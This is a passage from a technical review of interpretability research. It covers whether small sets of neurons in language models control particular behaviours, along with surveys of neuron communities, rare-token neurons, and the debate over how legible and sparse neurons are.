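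Later studies also support Tang and colleagues' claim that activating language neurons can change the language of a model's output. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports this for several languages but notes that the fluency of the resulting text needs more testing. In an experiment on antonyms, Arora and colleagues found many neurons tied to particular languages, but none that determined the output language alone, unlike the neuron that switches Qwen3-4B to Chinese. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a single direction to a model's internal vectors could change the output language, but removing that direction didn't erase the model's representation of the language.

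### Varying the wording, the template and the model

Some neurons that seem specific to a language may instead respond to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) tested this by rewriting text in the Latin alphabet and by shuffling its words. Neurons whose responses changed little were more necessary for producing text than the others. It found no small set whose removal selectively disrupted linguistic structure. A set that looks specific to Hindi when tested only in Devanagari might therefore be specific to that script.

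Templates cause a similar problem on narrower tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each phenomenon's 1,000 sentence pairs in half and found that 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same for both halves. When they arbitrarily labelled correct sentences "correct" or "incorrect", the overlap was about 1%, so consistently noisy or very active units can't explain the result. Both halves still used automatically generated sentences of the same kind, but the units also overlapped significantly with those found on other benchmarks, which differ in sentence length and construction. This is stronger evidence than the overlap between halves.

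Shared vocabulary could also make tasks in one domain appear to share a mechanism. Han and colleagues grouped their tasks by shared neurons and compared the groups with the four domains, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. This grouping scored 0.78, while grouping by the similarity of the prompts' meanings scored at most 0.39. In the small version of GPT-2, which handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones, the same analysis separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the separation in the larger models.

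Before calling a set of neurons specific to verb agreement, researchers should choose the neurons using some sentence templates and test the ablation on others, with new nouns and verbs. The ablation should disrupt agreement in questions ("Are the parents...") as well as statements. The model should still use the same words correctly in other ways, such as choosing the right tense, and should still match "these" to a plural noun. The comparison tasks should be about as difficult as verb agreement, or researchers should report the change in the model's margin between right and wrong answers as well as its accuracy.

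Results can differ greatly between models. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiment, ablating the units lowered accuracy by an average of 20.9% in a Gemma model but by 0.8% in a DeepSeek model, which is less than the average effect of random units across all seven models. A neuron's position in a layer means nothing outside its own model, so researchers have to repeat the whole search to check a result in another one. They can then see whether the search finds a set of similar size that damages the same tasks and leaves the same other tasks intact.

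## Surveys of whole models: how common small controlling sets are

Researchers choose tasks like verb agreement and addition because they are easy to score, and often because earlier work suggested the search would succeed. Failures, such as Liu's search for a neuron that controls output format, get less attention. If researchers tried fifty behaviours and published only the five with small controlling sets, readers would see only successes, although the true success rate was one in ten.

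Even a fair sample of named tasks would be weak evidence of how much of a model's ordinary processing depends on small sets of neurons. The "an" neurons are among the best examples known, but only a small fraction of the words in English text come right after "an". The tasks people name may also not match how processing is divided within the model.

### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

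Shilov and colleagues therefore started with text instead of tasks. They took ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and a quarter each from English Wikipedia and pages about mathematics, and added about half a million more from sources such as computer code, quizzes and text in other languages. For each prompt, they scored the neurons in the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B by activation times gradient and kept the top five in each layer, 150 in total. They left out the last two layers because even single prompts seemed to depend on many neurons there.

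The next step was to find neurons that keep appearing together. A simple count of shared prompts would mislead, because two neurons that each appear on many prompts will often coincide by chance. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this with a z-score. A simple version is

expected = (prompts with neuron A × prompts with neuron B) ÷ all prompts

z = (observed − expected) ÷ √expected

Shilov and colleagues connected two neurons if they shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8. Suppose two neurons appear on 1,000 and 2,000 of the ten million prompts. By chance, they would share 0.2 prompts on average, so if they share five, z is about 10.7 and they are connected. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts would share 100,000 by chance. If they share 100,500, z is only about 1.6, so they are not connected.

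This gave Shilov and colleagues a graph of neurons joined by weighted links, which they divided into communities with a standard clustering method, the Leiden algorithm. The algorithm has a setting called the resolution. Roughly, a neuron belongs in a community only if its average z-score with the members exceeds the resolution, counting missing links as zero, so higher resolutions produce smaller, more tightly linked communities. No single resolution suits every behaviour, so they used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. They then removed the "always on" neurons and discarded any community with more than 128 members.

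Finally, they applied their three ablation tests to new prompts, testing each community only on prompts where at least one of its members was among the top five in its layer. They call a prompt "explained" if some community passes all three tests in at least one layer.

### One prompt in ten

The share of prompts explained depends on how many layers a single community must account for, and on how large it can be.

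| Largest community allowed | Layers it must explain | New prompts explained |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

The test in the first row is easy to pass, because a community only has to account for one layer's contribution at the last token while attention and the other 31 layers work normally. The result in the third row is more impressive, because Shilov and colleagues silenced nearly all of the 172,000 neurons in twelve layers at the last token and the prediction hardly changed.

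Some prompts would pass by luck, since each can be tested against many communities and many combinations of layers. The shuffled communities described earlier, which contain the same important neurons in scrambled groups, give a rough estimate of how many. In a smaller run, they explained about 3% of prompts, while the real communities explained 9.94%. Some of that 3% isn't error, because any group containing a neuron that carries most of a layer's contribution could pass. But such passes don't show that the group works as a unit, so only about seven percentage points of the coverage depend on grouping the right neurons. This baseline applies to the one-layer standard, and shuffled groups would presumably do worse across twelve layers.

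The communities carried over to new text. They explained 10.2% of the prompts used to find them and 10.3% of the new ones, so they didn't simply reflect quirks of the first set.

A few communities account for much of the coverage. At the best single resolution, the communities together explain 5.7% of prompts, and ten of them explain about 1.5% of prompts. The "an" community alone passes the test on about one in 436 of the new prompts, or roughly 2% of all those explained at any resolution.

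### What the communities do

Shilov and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, classify 5,281 communities from that resolution, each of which explained at least ten new prompts. For each community, they gave it up to 100 prompts with the studied model's predictions before and after ablation.

| Type of behaviour | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
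| Holding back or favouring a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Completing a partly written word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Copying, recall and calculation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

There are few grammar communities, but each applies to a lot of text. Phrase communities are numerous and mostly narrow. These classified communities explain at most 5.7% of all prompts, so grammar accounts for less than 1%, and copying, recall and calculation together for less than 0.2%. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be wrong or too broad, so these figures are only a rough guide.

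Many of the behaviours are too narrow for a researcher to think of testing. Two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fractions". After "we could conceivably give", the model gives that word a probability of 0.21, which rises to 0.74 without the two neurons. Another six neurons promote "each" when it begins the phrase "each other" but not in other uses.

Other communities have more recognisable functions. Nine neurons in nine layers help choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Nine neurons in the first seven layers detect a plural "s", and without them the model treats the preceding word as singular. Eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 support addition, and 42 in layers 18 to 21 support multiplication, division and conversions from kilometres to miles.

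Removing the multiplication community makes the model complete "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. The answer is still about the right size, so these neurons seem to help compute the product rather than select multiplication as the operation. The survey only removed neurons, so it can't show whether activating any of these communities would start the behaviour. It also doesn't measure specificity properly, because removing a community could damage predictions for which that community doesn't pass the sufficiency test, and the coverage figures wouldn't count that damage.

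### The other nine prompts in ten

An unexplained prompt may depend on many neurons, or on a small set that the search missed. Shilov and colleagues say the search could have missed a set because the discovery text contained too few examples of the behaviour, the attribution score ranked the neurons too low, or the clustering failed to group them. At each resolution, the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community, so a neuron involved in two behaviours can be separated from one of its groups. Pooling six resolutions only partly fixes this. The search also ignores neurons that act at earlier tokens.

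More text of the same kind and finer adjustments to the clustering are unlikely to raise coverage much. Using 14 resolutions instead of six raised it only from 10.28% to 10.37%. The run with about a million prompts explained nearly as many as the run with ten million, although the two also differed in other ways. Tracking neurons across several tokens or letting communities overlap might raise coverage more.

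The layer test also excludes prompts whose predictions barely depend on a community's layers. These prompts count as unexplained, even though the layers had little effect to explain.

Shilov and colleagues suggest that training might dedicate a few neurons to a behaviour that is frequent and needs an exact answer, such as grammar or closing brackets. Dedicated neurons reduce interference from other behaviours but take up capacity, so they may not be worthwhile for rarer ones. This is speculation, and frequent behaviours are also easier for the method to find. Small sets may therefore explain more than the 10.3% found here, and the figure may differ for other models or very different text.

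### Neurons that affect rare words

An alternative to clustering is to measure one effect for every neuron in a layer. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) did this for rare words in *Emergent Specialization*. (This is not the Liu who wrote *Leverage Is Not Reach*.) They set each neuron in the last MLP layer to its average activation, one at a time, and measured the absolute change in loss (the negative log probability of the correct token).

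Over the middle of the ranking, influence followed a power law:

log(influence) = β − κ × log(rank)

If κ were 0.5, for instance, the neuron ranked 400th would have half the influence of the one ranked 100th. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7% of neurons, or about 70, had more influence than this trend predicts. About 11% followed the trend, and the remaining 87% had very little influence. The top group was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

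A follow-up by the same researchers, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), found a similar group of neurons in several Pythia and GPT-2 models, typically about 1% of the last layer. The group appeared only for rare tokens, while for common tokens influence declined smoothly with no separate top group. Activations within the group also varied together more than those of random neurons.

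Liu and colleagues conclude that the rare-token neurons are coordinated but don't form distinct clusters. The evidence for coordination is stronger than the evidence against clusters. In all five models they list, a measure of clustering was higher for the rare-token neurons than for random ones, and in some it was about twice as high. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, but the lack of significance in the others is weak evidence that the clusters don't exist. The evidence against a dedicated route into these neurons is somewhat better, because removing a single attention head affected their activity about as little as removing a random head, while removing all the heads in a layer cut it by 45% to 50%.

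These studies show that influence over rare words is concentrated, but predicting rare words is a much broader task than closing a bracket. The score also ignores direction, so a neuron that helps on half of the rare words and hurts on the other half can rank highly. Because the ranking comes from ablating neurons one at a time, it doesn't show the effect of ablating the whole group.

### The dispute over whether neurons are legible

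In autumn 2026, a broader argument began over whether researchers can understand neurons individually. In an essay that October, Cammarata argued that they can, and that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project whose explanations worked for only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. Based on preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one job each.

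Cammarata explains most of the remaining confusion by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think these uses were unrelated. Cammarata presents the 90% figure as a rough guide. It depends on how much weight weak activations are given and on what counts as a single use.

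The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues tests the idea more systematically. They traced which other neurons drive a neuron and which use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given short written descriptions, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to reject than text on a similar subject. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

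Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the model's answer, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A description of when a neuron activates can miss this contribution. For example, an automated description of when the neuron that helps produce "John" activates doesn't mention the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the reverse of its write direction, and that reverse corresponds to "John".

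Their finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer is therefore compatible with many neurons responding to unrelated inputs. The figure is for individual occasions, so a neuron could still add one concept in one context and a different concept in another. Their other main finding, that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, may help explain why the "an" neurons can replace one another despite being in six different layers.

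Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still hold the older view that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. They start from this view to study the connections in a one-layer model, so their experiments don't settle whether it holds for large ones. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a basic unit to account accurately for the model's internal activity and to stay clear when the text changes. According to the paper, neither neurons nor the learned features that many researchers prefer fully meet both requirements.

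A possible compromise is that superposition exists but mostly outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions by more than 100 to one. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more space than superposition saved.

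The choice of text could affect all of these results. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected. The author lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The same concern applies to the community survey, since most of its prompts came from educational pages, Wikipedia and mathematics.

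Legibility is only indirect evidence of control. Removing a neuron that has a single function is less likely to damage unrelated behaviours, which makes specific control more plausible. But a thousand neurons could share the same clear function, in which case no small set of them would control the behaviour.

### Few active neurons and few controlling neurons

The dispute also produced figures on how many neurons a model needs for each token. These figures are not evidence about how many neurons control a behaviour, because either number can be small while the other is large.

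The number of neurons active in a layer does not determine how many control a particular behaviour. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which only 500 are active on a given token. If all 500 contribute equally to the choice between "is" and "are", ablating six of them removes just 1.2% of the signal. If instead all 10,000 are active but only six affect that choice, while the rest affect topic, tone and spelling, those six control it.

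Tigges and colleagues measured the first kind of sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons in each layer. Keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, making correct tokens about 6% less likely on average.

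The 320 neurons can be different for every token, whereas a set that controls verb agreement should matter across many sentences that require agreement. The experiment therefore shows that much of the weak activity is dispensable, but not that any fixed group of neurons controls a behaviour.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the result extends to other models. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. The table covers the dense families, whose models have no separate experts.

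| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. Larger models are therefore relatively sparser but harder to follow neuron by neuron. Part of the rise may come from the test, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, and a 2.9% increase in loss then allows less absolute error.

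inneratom-ai also found that the original figure of 7.8% leaves something out. The Qwen model has a shared expert that works on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Counting it, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%, which is still sparse but less so than the original figure suggests.

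Neurons inside experts can also look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's sorting did. This check has not yet been run on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

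These counts are compatible with the "an" result. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model support everything involved in predicting a token, and a few of them could still determine a narrow part of it. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that activity in Gemma-2-2B's MLP layers was widely distributed, yet small sets of neurons acted as "causal choke points" for particular outputs. Their effects held up in comparisons with random neurons and other controls, though the post expresses less confidence that the pattern extends to other tasks and models.

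The community survey provides evidence of both kinds of sparsity, but only for the prompts it explains and the layers where a community passes. In those cases, silencing almost all the other neurons at the last token has little effect, while removing the community changes the prediction. Shilov and colleagues surveyed a single model, so their results can't show whether controlling sets also grow with model size.
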